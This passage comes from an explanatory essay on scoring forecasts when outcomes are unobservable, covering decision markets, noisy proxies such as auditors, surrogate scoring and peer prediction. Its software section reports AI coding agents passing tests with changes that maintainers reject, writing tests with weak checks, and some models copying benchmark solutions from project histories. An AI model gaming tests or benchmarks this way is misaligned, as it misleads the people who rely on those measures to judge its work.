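The firm doesn't need a lottery if it can see how every plan turns out. Della Penna allows a label to be a whole set of outcomes, one for each action. The firm can then add up ordinary proper scores for all the forecasts and always carry out the best plan. Most principals have to pay for such a label, though a small investor gets one free from the stock exchange.

The firm might first move two similar branch offices, one by each plan, and toss a coin to decide which office gets which plan. One pair of offices gives little evidence about which plan is better, but it is enough for scoring, because a proper score requires only one fair draw of each outcome to make honest forecasting the best strategy.

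Suppose a successful migration is worth $1 million. A lottery that runs B 1 per cent of the time costs the firm $2,500 on average, and one that runs it 10 per cent of the time costs $25,000. A pair of pilots at $20,000 would cost more than the first lottery but less than the second, and would also spare the firm the very large payments. Pilots make sense for work that is quick, cheap and reversible on a small scale, but they don't help a company considering a merger or choosing a chief executive.

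A simulator can be even cheaper, but the label then records what happened in the simulation. If the engineers built the simulator on the adviser's assumptions, the label isn't external. Pilots have a milder form of this weakness, since a plan that works at a branch office may fail at headquarters.

### Paying the adviser a share of the result

A firm that pays a single adviser a share of the result can follow the adviser's recommendation every time, without choosing at random. Chen and colleagues show that such schemes work for any principal who wants the highest expected value.

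Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows how the firm can also learn the expected value of the recommended plan. The firm sells the adviser shares in the project at rising prices. Suppose each share pays $1 if the migration succeeds, and the first costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on. An adviser who recommends A expects to gain on every share that costs less than 50 cents, so they buy 49 and expect a profit of $12.25. If they recommended B, they would buy only 24 shares and expect a profit of $3. The firm can estimate how likely the adviser thinks success is from the number of shares they buy.

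Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, without a lottery, the firm can't get much more than this. Any scheme in which the adviser always earns the most by recommending the best plan amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares. Such a scheme can't also reward the adviser for accurately forecasting, say, the chance of a late finish, because the adviser would then favor plans whose results are easy to predict. Boeken and colleagues propose a small added score that avoids this problem, but only if the firm knows a minimum gap between the values of its plans. The firm learns nothing about B except that the adviser prefers A.

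The scheme can include several advisers, but none of them may sell shares short, because a short seller would profit from bad advice. It also needs a payoff that someone can measure, and a school choosing a history curriculum, for example, has no profit to share. Hudson adds that the scheme can fail if the outcome changes what the principal values or whether the principal can report it honestly.

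Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, combine the two approaches. One adviser gets a share of the profit in return for revealing a private signal, and the principal scores everyone else on how well they forecast that signal. The principal can then always choose the action that looks best, as long as the adviser doesn't collude with the forecasters.

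### A market that awarded grants

In 2025 Optimism, an organization behind a group of blockchain networks called the Superchain, used a conditional market to award real grants. It wanted to increase the value of the crypto assets that people deposit with projects on those networks. The five projects with the highest forecasts would each get 100,000 OP, Optimism's token. The Grants Council, a committee that normally awards such money, would pick five from the same list. Forecasters traded with play money, but the most successful could earn real tokens. Optimism did not use a lottery, so forecasters could gain by influencing which projects were chosen.

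Futarchy is the economist Robin Hanson's idea of letting prediction markets choose policies. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 people made 5,898 trades on 22 projects, after the organizers removed 4,122 suspected bots. Forecasters had to estimate how much each project's deposits would grow in the 84 days from March 20 if it received a grant, as Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* explains. Public data showed how much every project grew, but nobody could see how much the projects without a grant would have grown with one.

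The market and the council agreed on two of their five projects. Deposits with the market's five grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits with the council's top five. Most of the difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point behind the fifth. The market's picks included the two projects that grew most, but also the one that did worst of all those either side chose. This is weak evidence that the market chose better, because the two sides differed on only three projects each.

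The forecasts were much too high. The market predicted growth of about $239 million for its five projects, and one reader put the real figure at about $31 million. Rocket Pool, the favorite with predicted growth of $59 million, recorded none, apparently after some confusion about which deposits would count. Optimism thinks that forecasters may have inflated their predictions because they had no real money to lose, and that some may have traded to influence the awards. The prizes may also have encouraged people with little play money to bet on long shots, because Optimism based 75 per cent of the reward on percentage profit, according to its *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025).

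A participant in the council's selection also objected to the comparison, writing that the council had received little more than a list of names and that a random selection would have been a better benchmark. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual application process.

A second trial used real money. *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols* (Geer, 2025) describes a market run in July 2025 for the Uniswap Foundation, which supports another crypto project. Forecasters staked a digital currency tied to the dollar on which of four lending services would attract the most deposits on a network called Unichain. The service with the highest forecast would win a $100,000 grant, again without a lottery. The Uniswap Foundation (2025) reports that the grant went to Morpho.

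Betting real money gives forecasters a reason to be careful, but it doesn't stop people with a stake in the decision from spending money to sway it. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a project's proposer can make its conditional price look good without creating matching value. A lottery wouldn't remove that incentive. If a project has a 99 per cent chance of a $100,000 grant when its forecast is highest and a 1 per cent chance otherwise, its backers can still gain up to $98,000 on average by pushing the forecast up.

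## When can a proxy stand in for the outcome?

A lottery tests every forecast, but only because the firm sometimes runs the worse plan. The firm can avoid this if it can score the forecasts against something other than the outcome. Suppose an independent auditor inspects both plans and passes or fails each one. The firm asks the adviser how likely each plan is to pass, runs the plan that looks better, and scores both forecasts against the auditor's findings.

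The adviser no longer gains by understating A's chances, because the firm checks that forecast whichever plan it runs. The choice of plan doesn't affect the adviser's score, so the firm can pick the better-looking plan every time. It can also pay the adviser as soon as the auditor reports. But the firm learns how likely the adviser thinks each plan is to pass the audit, which is useful only if audit results are related to success.

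### Three ways to find a proxy

Wang and Pfeiffer's 2023 paper on proxy forecasting describes three mechanisms for groups of forecasters, using the example of a company choosing which of two products to make. In the first mechanism, the principal has a private signal, a noisy hint about whether one of the products would succeed.

1. Each forecaster also gets a hint about one of the products. The hints are equally reliable, and their errors are independent of one another.
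2. The forecasters take turns to state, for each product, the probability that the principal's hint is favorable. Each can revise the previous forecasts.
3. The principal reveals her hint and pays each forecaster for improving the score, as in a decision market.
4. She combines the final forecasts with her own hint and chooses the product more likely to succeed.

Her hint concerns only one product, so the forecasters mustn't know which. If they did, they would have no reason to be careful about the other.

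Suppose both products start with an even chance of success and every hint is right two times in three. The first forecaster gets a favorable hint about the first product, which raises its chance to 2/3. The chance that the principal's hint is also favorable is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, so the honest forecast is 5/9. (The paper's version of this example uses 0.67, which is the chance of success.) The second forecaster gets a favorable hint about the second product and raises that forecast to 5/9 too. The principal's hint about the first product is unfavorable, so she chooses the second. The first forecaster loses points for an honest and reasonable forecast, which will happen fairly often with a proxy this noisy.

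If a principal has no hint, they can use the second mechanism, in which an adviser with a share of the profit supplies the hint. The forecasters can collect their pay immediately, but the adviser has to wait until the product makes or loses money.

The third mechanism removes the wait by designating two forecasters as "peers". Each peer announces a hint, and the principal rewards them for agreeing more often than they would by chance, which she estimates from their answers on earlier tasks. This is a form of peer prediction, which uses people's reports as labels for one another. One peer's hint then becomes the proxy that everyone else forecasts. The mechanism fails if the peers collude with each other or with the other forecasters.

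Wang and Pfeiffer simulated the first mechanism with three learning programs as forecasters, two possible actions, and hints that were right two times in three. The forecasting error levelled off after about 5 million rounds, and from then on the principal chose as well as a Bayesian calculation that used everybody's hints. But the simulated principal was also learning how to turn forecasts into decisions, by choosing partly at random and observing the results. A firm that moves one computer system cannot learn this way, so it has to know in advance how closely its proxy follows success. Wang and Pfeiffer left tests with human forecasters to later work.

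### What noise costs

Suppose the auditor is right two times in three about either plan. A plan with a chance p of success then passes the audit with probability

2/3 × p + 1/3 × (1 − p) = 1/3 + p/3.

The adviser's beliefs of 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B become audit forecasts of 0.5 and 0.417. Every difference between beliefs shrinks to a third, and because the Brier score squares errors, the expected penalty for a lie shrinks to a ninth. Reporting A's chance of success as 0.2 instead of 0.5 would add 0.09 to the expected penalty if the firm could score the report against the real outcome. Under the audit, the same lie changes the forecast from 0.5 to 0.4 and adds 0.01.

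| How often the auditor is right | Honest forecasts for A and B | Penalty for a lie, as a share of the penalty with real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.5 and 0.25 | 100% |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 64% |
| 2 times in 3 | 0.5 and 0.417 | 11% |
| 6 times in 10 | 0.5 and 0.45 | 4% |

An adviser who cares only about the score still does best by forecasting honestly, however small the penalty for dishonesty. The size of the penalty matters if the adviser also cares which plan the firm chooses. Suppose the firm again pays $1,000 × (1 − (q − y)²) for a forecast q and a label y. An adviser who wants B to win can lower the forecast for A to just below the forecast for B. If the firm scored forecasts against real outcomes for both plans, this would cost the adviser $62.50 on average. With the audit it costs about $7, which the contractor for plan B could easily reimburse.

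### Correcting for known errors

The firm could ask for the chance of success itself and correct the score for the auditor's mistakes. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a formula for this, adapted from methods for training programs on data with wrong labels. Write e₁ for the probability that a plan that would succeed fails the audit, and e₀ for the probability that a plan that would fail passes it. For a given forecast, let S₁ be the score the adviser should get if the plan would succeed and S₀ the score if it would fail. The firm needs two payments, C₁ for a pass and C₀ for a fail, that average out to the right score in both cases:

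(1 − e₁)C₁ + e₁C₀ = S₁
e₀C₁ + (1 − e₀)C₀ = S₀

To find C₁, multiply the first equation by (1 − e₀) and the second by e₁, then subtract. A similar step gives C₀.

C₁ = [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)
C₀ = [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

For plan B, an honest forecast of 0.25 has a Brier score of −0.5625 if the plan would succeed and −0.0625 if it would fail. With both error rates at 1/3, the formulas reduce to C₁ = 2S₁ − S₀ and C₀ = 2S₀ − S₁, so the adviser gets −1.0625 if B passes the audit and 0.4375 if it fails the audit. If B would succeed, it passes the audit two times in three, and the average score is 2/3 × (−1.0625) + 1/3 × 0.4375, or −0.5625. If B would fail, the average is 1/3 × (−1.0625) + 2/3 × 0.4375, or −0.0625. Both averages equal the scores the adviser would have got from the real outcome.

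The adviser can now report a belief about success without knowing how reliable the auditor is, and lying worsens the score by as much on average as it would with real outcomes. But the correction doesn't add any information. In this example, the corrected score equals nine times the ordinary Brier score for the audit forecast, plus 2. Multiplying by nine makes the adviser's pay depend more on luck. The standard deviation of the score for plan B is 0.74, compared with 0.22 for a score based on the real outcome. Liu and Chen show that the variance grows rapidly as the two error rates approach a total of 1, where the audit gives no information about success and the formula divides by zero.

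The firm also has to know the error rates. If it uses the wrong ones, the adviser's best report is

(chance of passing the audit − assumed e₀) / (1 − assumed e₁ − assumed e₀),

or the nearest of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. Suppose the auditor wrongly passes bad plans five percentage points more often than the firm thinks. The adviser's best report for A then rises from 0.5 to 0.575. If the firm had thought the auditor was right only 55 per cent of the time, the same mistake would have raised it to 0.75. So the weaker the proxy, the more accurately the firm must know its faults.

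Liu and Chen prove that small mistakes in the rates produce only small mistakes in the expected score if the proxy is informative enough. They estimate the rates from how often people agree with one another, and on data from a forecasting competition the resulting scores came close to the true average Brier scores. Their method assumes that each person has the same error rates on every task. An auditor who favors one plan can reverse the order of the forecasts, while one who is equally lenient toward both plans may distort the forecasts but will leave them in the right order.

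### An honest forecast that picks the wrong plan

Suppose the auditor mainly checks documents, and plan B comes with excellent ones. B passes the audit with probability 0.9 if it would succeed and 0.6 if it would fail. The adviser still gives B a 0.25 chance of success, so the honest forecast for B's audit is

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.675.

The forecast for A is still 0.5. If the firm picks the plan with the higher forecast, it runs B and halves its chance of success. The adviser hasn't lied, and nobody has tampered with the audit. A larger payment or a different proper score would only encourage the adviser to report 0.675 for B more carefully.

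If the firm knows how lenient the auditor is toward B, it can recover the right answer, (0.675 − 0.6)/0.3 = 0.25. If it instead assumes the auditor is right two times in three about both plans, the correction makes things worse. The formula then gives 1.025 for B, so the adviser does best to report that B is certain to succeed.

Real proxies can be misaligned in this way. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examines programs that help people make decisions by predicting what an institution records. A hospital may want to know who needs care, but its records show what each patient's care cost. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but they have records only of who was arrested again. One of the five sources of bias the paper identifies in such labels is that a decision can affect the label and the target outcome differently. For example, a treatment program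 may improve patients' health and raise their medical costs, so a forecaster scored on costs would score better by predicting that the program does harm. The paper cites cases in which misaligned labels contributed to unequal access to medical care and to schools firing teachers without good reason. It also reports that very few experiments on how people work with predictive programs had studied these problems.

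An auditor's error rates on past migrations may also not hold for the next one. The auditor may be good at judging small offices but not headquarters, or consultants may learn over the years what auditors like to see. Statisticians call such a change distribution shift. Della Penna names misalignment and distribution shift as the characteristic risks of using a proxy.

### Studying the auditor instead of the plan

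Advisers also choose what to investigate, and a proxy can lead them to investigate the wrong things. Suppose the auditor is right two times in three and the adviser starts with a 0.5 probability that plan A will succeed. If the adviser learned for certain whether A would succeed, the expected Brier penalty on its forecast of the auditor's verdict would fall from 0.25 to 0.222, a gain of 0.028. If it learned the verdict in advance, the penalty would fall to zero, a gain of 0.25. Learning about the auditor can therefore reduce the adviser's penalty by up to nine times as much as learning about the plan, though only learning about the plan helps the firm.

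Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary jobs. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider workers with several duties, only some of which their employer can measure. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to focus on what the tests covered. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher was caught giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

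In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the burden of a worker's effort depends on the total attention given to all duties, so higher pay for one duty draws attention away from the others. They show that the best contract may be a fixed wage, even if the employer has a good measure of one duty and the worker responds strongly to incentives. The harder it is to measure the other duties, the weaker the case for rewarding the measurable one. They also describe related 1992 work by George Baker, in which a worker paid by an imperfect proxy puts effort into the wrong situations. The employer then does better with weaker incentives than standard theory recommends.

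One of their remedies is to give one person the duties that are easy to measure and another person the rest. The firm could pay one adviser by score to forecast the audit and pay a second a flat fee to look for faults that auditors tend to miss. The flat fee doesn't reward the second adviser for accuracy, but it also gives them no reason to ignore those faults.

### Software that passes its tests

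Software provides some of the best recent measurements of the gap between a proxy and what people want. Programmers propose changes to a shared project in pull requests, and its maintainers decide whether to merge them. Automated tests are a low-effort proxy for the maintainers' judgment. SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests to score AI coding agents, which write and edit software on their own, on 500 problems from real projects.

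METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 pull requests written by AI agents. The maintainers didn't know who had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them, so their judgment was a noisy label too. METR allowed for this by dividing acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The agents' success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests.

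Some of the rejected changes had poor style, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human programmers can usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study also came out in 2025, so the 24 points may not apply to newer agents in ordinary conditions. But the study showed that the error rates depended on which model did the work. GPT-5's changes had more problems with code quality than Anthropic's models' did, and the tests couldn't detect this. A firm that ranked contractors by test results could easily make the same mistake it made with plan B's audit.

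An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), gave 18 tasks from two projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and found none that a project could merge as it stood. By a rough estimate, the four that had passed the tests needed an average of 26 more minutes of human work. Poor formatting and missing documentation were about as common in attempts that passed as in those that failed. In this small sample, the test result was a useful guide to whether the code worked but almost no guide to the rest of the job, which is the situation Holmstrom and Milgrom worried about.

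Maintainers' acceptance is also only a proxy for whether a change does what it promises. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured the effects of 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to improve software performance. Eighteen delivered the improvement by the study's standard, while nine had no significant effect or made performance worse. In 17 of the 28 cases that could be checked, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence that the change had worked.

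Acceptance rates also depend on the kind of work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects had merged 71 per cent of a large collection of agents' pull requests, with rates from 43 per cent for GitHub's Copilot to 83 per cent for OpenAI's Codex. Projects merged 84 per cent of changes to documentation, but only 27 per cent of Copilot's attempts to improve performance. An agent scored on acceptance rate could therefore raise its score by sticking to documentation. The 71 per cent figure isn't comparable with METR's results, which might suggest a lower rate, because METR's maintainers judged single attempts at a fixed set of problems.

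Agents often write tests as well as code. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, classified 86,156 changes that agents had made to test files and found that 80.2 per cent had weak explicit checks or none. A test without checks runs the code but doesn't verify that the result is right. If the firm judged a contractor by whether the contractor's own tests passed, the contractor would be setting the label for the work.

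### Tests that leak

A test can become a worse proxy through use, even if nobody changes it. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified as an improvement on an older benchmark, and developers used it widely to report progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped using it. The problems and their solutions came from public projects, so they had ended up in AI models' training data. All the leading models OpenAI checked could reproduce the original solution or details of the problem statement for some tasks.

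The tests had other faults that made the leak more valuable. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and they found serious faults in the tests or instructions for 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the instructions never mentioned, so a program that had seen the original solution could pass while one that solved the problem independently would fail. METR's maintainers had found such a wrongful rejection in only one of the 27 problems they checked, but that sample was small, and OpenAI had deliberately looked among the problems most likely to be faulty.

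OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete work pass. If 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, a model that passed 80 per cent of all the tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

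Suppose the firm scores forecasts against hidden tests that 90 per cent of good plans and 20 per cent of bad plans pass. A plan with a 0.25 chance of success then has a 0.375 chance of passing. If the tests leak and 80 per cent of bad plans now pass, the plan's chance of passing rises to 0.825. A firm that still corrects for the old error rates will reward the adviser for reporting (0.825 − 0.2)/0.7, or about 0.89, when the plan's chance of success is still 0.25.

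The firm can notice the change by sometimes comparing test results with the outcomes of the plans it ran. This gives error rates only for those plans, and the rates may differ for rejected plans, so the firm may still need an occasional pilot or lottery. It can also keep replacing the tests. OpenAI favors tasks that experts write in private and trained reviewers grade as a whole, which costs much more than automated testing.

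## Can other advisers' reports replace the outcome?

A firm with no audit or test that it trusts can hire a second adviser and use that adviser's report as the label for scoring the first. This peer report is available as soon as the second adviser answers, even if there will never be an outcome to observe, for example because the firm decides not to carry out the plan.

Paying advisers for agreeing with each other, the obvious way to use such a label, can reward them for hiding what they know. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so if eBay paid her for agreeing with the next buyer, she would report a good experience. To avoid this, the paper proposes peer prediction, which turns each person's report into a forecast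 of somebody else's report and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

### Turning a report into a forecast

Suppose plan A is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Anyone who inspects it gets a reading of "high" or "low", and readings are right 80 per cent of the time. Two advisers inspect the plan separately and tell the firm their readings. If an adviser says "high", the firm does the following:

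1. It works out that the plan now has a 0.8 chance of being sound.
2. It works out the chance that the other adviser also read "high", which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68.
3. It treats 0.68 as the adviser's forecast and scores it against the other adviser's report.

If the adviser says "low", the forecast is 0.32. Suppose the adviser has read "high" and believes the peer will be honest. Under the Brier score, the adviser's expected score is −0.2176 for saying "high" and −0.3472 for saying "low". After a "low" reading, an honest report again has an expected score of −0.2176 and a false one −0.3472. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no adviser can expect to gain by misreporting while the others are honest.

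The peer's report is a proxy that is right four times in five. A false report worsens the adviser's expected score by 0.13 here, compared with 0.36 if the firm could score a forecast of 0.8 or 0.2 against the plan's real condition.

Paying for agreement would also have worked in this symmetric case, but it fails in an example from Miller and colleagues. In their example, 85 per cent of people who try a good product like it, and so do 45 per cent of people who try a bad one. If good and bad products are equally common, someone who disliked the product still thinks the next person has a 54 per cent chance of liking it, so paying for agreement would encourage her to lie. With peer prediction and the logarithmic score, she expects −0.69 for honesty and −0.75 for lying, because if she says she liked the product, she is scored on a forecast that the next person has a 71 per cent chance of liking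 it.

The firm can also encourage careful work by paying more per point of score. An adviser who skips the inspection and guesses has an expected score of −0.2824, and inspecting the plan raises it by 0.0648. If an inspection costs the adviser $500, the firm has to pay more than about $7,700 per point to make inspecting worthwhile. Larger payments can also outweigh an adviser's stake in the decision.

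This method requires the firm and the advisers to start from the same beliefs. An adviser who thinks that 90 per cent of such plans are sound will, even after a "low" reading, give the peer a 62 per cent chance of reading "high". The firm would forecast that chance as 32 per cent if the adviser reported "low" and 68 per cent if the adviser reported "high". Because 68 is closer to 62, the adviser expects a better score from saying "high". Miller and colleagues suggest also asking advisers for their starting beliefs, preferably before they inspect anything.

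### When everyone says "high"

Suppose both advisers say "high" without looking at the plan. The firm scores each adviser's forecast of 0.68 against the other's report, which is certain to be "high", so each gets −0.1024 instead of the −0.2176 they would expect from honesty. The firm pays more and learns nothing about the plan, while the advisers save the cost of inspecting it. Neither has a reason to switch, because an adviser who said "low" while the other said "high" would get −0.4624.

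This is an uninformative equilibrium, a weakness peer prediction has always had. In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett note that honesty is typically not the highest-paying equilibrium. Jurca and Faltings (2009) showed that if there are two possible answers and the firm compares each adviser with one peer, at least one of the two empty answers always pays more than honesty.

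With three or more advisers, the firm can balance its budget by charging each adviser the amount that another one earns. If everyone says "high", each adviser nets zero, which is also what honest advisers of equal skill can expect to net. Empty answers no longer earn advisers extra money, but they still save each adviser $500 on inspections.

### Comparing answers across many plans

If the advisers judge many similar plans, the firm can subtract the agreement it would have seen anyway. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed this in 2013 for questions with two possible answers. In a simple version, the firm pays an adviser $1 for agreeing with a peer about one plan, then takes back $1 if the adviser's answer about a second plan matches the peer's answer about a third. The advisers must not know which plans the firm will use for each comparison, or they could agree on the first and differ on the others.

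With the same 80 per cent readings, two advisers could expect the following.

| What both advisers do | Chance of agreeing on the same plan | Chance of agreeing on different plans | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect and report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | $0.18 |
| Always say "high" | 1 | 1 | $0 |
| Toss separate coins | 0.50 | 0.50 | $0 |
| Inspect and report the opposite | 0.68 | 0.50 | $0.18 |
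| Say "high" for the longer half of the plans | 1 | 0.50 | $0.50 |

This removes the reward for giving the same answer every time. Advisers who both reverse their readings earn as much as honest ones, but no more. The last row is more worrying, because advisers who both judge a plan by its length earn nearly three times as much as honest ones, even though length is easy to see and may have nothing to do with quality. The theory rules this out by assuming that advisers can use only their own readings and that the plans otherwise look alike.

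Shnayder and colleagues extended the method to questions with more than two answers in 2016. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated several such mechanisms on three million peer grades from the online course platform edX. They also studied what happens when graders coordinate on signals that carry little information, such as an essay's length.

The method also needs many similar questions. A firm that moves one computer system can't use the method unless it asks its advisers about many comparable parts of the job.

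### Letting a later report settle the score

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) presents a mechanism that works for a single question and also combines the advisers' information into one forecast. It scores advisers against the forecast of an adviser who reports later and knows more.

1. The advisers report one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and gives a new one.
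2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.
3. The last forecast, r, becomes the label. An adviser who moved the forecast from q₀ to q earns r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).
4. The last few advisers get a flat fee instead.

Suppose the forecast starts at 0.5 and the first adviser reads "high", which justifies a forecast of 0.8. If everyone else is honest, the adviser expects the last forecast to be 0.8 on average, because if they expected later evidence to raise it, they should already have raised it themselves. Reporting 0.8 is then worth 0.19, the same as if the firm could score the report against the plan's real condition.

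The label isn't strictly external, because the last adviser has read the earlier reports, and an adviser near the end of the sequence can exploit this. Suppose readings are right only 60 per cent of the time, and two "high" readings have raised the forecast to 0.69. The third adviser also reads "high" and should report 0.77. If the fourth adviser's forecast will be the label, the third expects to earn 0.0155 by being honest. By pretending to have read "low", the third can lower the forecast to 0.6 and mislead the fourth, whose forecast will then average 0.61. The third then expects to earn 0.0164. If the label is the fifth adviser's forecast instead, the third expects to earn only 0.0139 by lying, because more independent information dilutes the lie's effect on the label.

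The last few advisers get a flat fee because too few readings follow theirs to limit their influence on the label. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this influence shrinks at least geometrically as more independent readings come in. By their formula, if readings are right 80 per cent of the time, 21 later readings guarantee that a false report moves the expected label by no more than one percentage point. If readings are right 60 per cent of the time, the same guarantee requires 149. These bounds are cautious, so fewer readings may be enough. To score 20 advisers under the first guarantee, though, a firm would have to recruit about 40.

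The firm could instead run two separate markets on the same question and use each to settle the other. No adviser could then mislead the person who sets their label. But each market would pool only half the information, and advisers would have some incentive to hedge toward the starting forecast, since they couldn't be sure what advisers in the other market knew.

Srinivasan and colleagues assume that advisers share the same starting beliefs, are perfectly rational, and make independent errors. Under these assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, and a market in which everyone repeats the opening forecast pays nothing. Advisers can still profit by colluding. If the first adviser moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.99 and everyone else repeats 0.99, the first earns 0.64 and can share the money with the others. If they are honest, the advisers whose forecasts are scored can expect at most 0.69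 in total, however many there are. Srinivasan and colleagues consider experiments the most important next step.

Settling an ordinary prediction market on its own closing price doesn't make it reliable. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares such a market to a bubble with no underlying value, and calls the name "self-resolving prediction markets" a misnomer for sequential peer prediction. It also discusses a 2019 market on whether scientific findings would replicate, where the replications took so long that the organizers settled the bets on the final prices. Those prices had correctly predicted 75 per cent of the results, but the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so this isn't evidence that self-settlement works.

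The firm also has to control how it picks the later report. Della Penna argues that the scored adviser must not choose which report becomes the label, write the summary that the later adviser reads, or supply the criteria for judging whether the two agree. He suggests splitting the reports into two groups, using one to make the decision and the other to make the labels, then swapping them.

### Paying on the shared record or on the others' majority

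Suppose the firm wants to know whether its data and its new machines use the same format. The data and the machines are each equally likely to use either of two formats. One group of advisers checks the data, another group of the same size checks the machines, and every adviser is right 70 per cent of the time. The firm takes the majority view in each group and records whether the two views match. How should it pay the advisers?

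Della Penna first considers payments that depend only on this shared record and on whether the formats really matched. An adviser's report can affect such a payment only by changing the group's majority, which requires the other advisers to split evenly. The probability of an even split is 0.26 in a group of five and 0.03 in a group of 21. If payments range from $0 to $1, an adviser can therefore expect to lose at most $0.26 by lying in the smaller group and $0.03 in the larger one.

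The alternative is to pay each adviser $1 for agreeing with the majority of the others, with a coin toss to settle ties. This label is external because it leaves out the adviser's own report. The expected loss from lying is now (2 × 0.7 − 1)(2μ − 1), where μ is the chance that the others' majority is right.

| Advisers in each group | Most a lie can cost when pay depends on the shared record | Cost of a lie when pay depends on the others' majority |
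|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.26 | $0.23 |
| 11 | $0.10 | $0.32 |
| 21 | $0.03 | $0.37 |

Suppose an adviser in a group of 21 could gain $1,000 by lying to bring about a wrong decision. To outweigh that gain, payments based on the shared record would have to vary by at least $32,000, while payments based on the others' majority would have to vary by only about $2,700. In a group of five, neither method has a clear advantage.

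A lie would cost an adviser exactly as much if the firm included their own report in the majority they were paid for agreeing with. Their report would change that majority only if the others were tied, and then they would agree with the result whichever answer they gave. The shared record gives weak incentives because the payment ignores what each adviser said, not because the record includes their own report. A firm that eventually saw the right answer could avoid the problem by scoring each report against it.

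The majority label also doesn't solve the problem of empty answers. In a group of 21, honest advisers agree with the others' majority about 69 per cent of the time, while advisers who all name the same format agree every time. The firm also needs to know whether one person is reporting under several names. Suppose one person controls three of the five names in a group, inspects once and gives the same answer under each. When any of those three names is scored, the "others" include two of that person's own reports, and the cost of lying falls from $0.23 to $0.08 per payment. Della Penna notes that leaving out one name at a time does little good if one actor has several.

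### Do people really coordinate on empty answers?

Miller and colleagues acknowledged that raters could collude to earn more. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, in which many groups settled on uninformative answers although players could not talk to one another. Players were told a story about children collecting candy on Halloween from a house that gave out M&M's and gummy bears in proportions that depended on its hidden type. Each player privately received one candy and could claim to have received either kind. In four versions of the game, groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds, and their pay depended on one another's claims. After each round they saw a summary of what the others had claimed.

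| Payment rule | Honest play pays | Everyone making the same claim pays | Games that ended with everyone making the same claim | Games that ended in honest play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim pays best | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% on the better-paid claim | About 5% |
| Both claims pay equally | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Breaking ranks pays | $0.90 | $0.80 | None settled there | None |
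| Identical claims pay badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

The last two rules stopped players from settling on a single claim, but they didn't make groups honest. Under the third rule, more than half the players answered almost at random, perhaps because the rule was hard to follow. When the empty answers paid badly, 16 per cent of players were honest throughout, but no group settled on honesty.

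Gao and colleagues also had 411 people play alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds of them told the truth in every round. They concluded that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than strategic play. That seems fair for candy, which players could identify without effort. The experiment gives little evidence on whether a flat fee would persuade a consultant to spend a week inspecting a plan. The solo players also had nobody to coordinate with, so they differed from the other players in more than the pay rule. Two consultants who meet once have less time to develop a convention than a group that plays 20 rounds, although they may be able to phone each other.

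### The same mistake without an agreement

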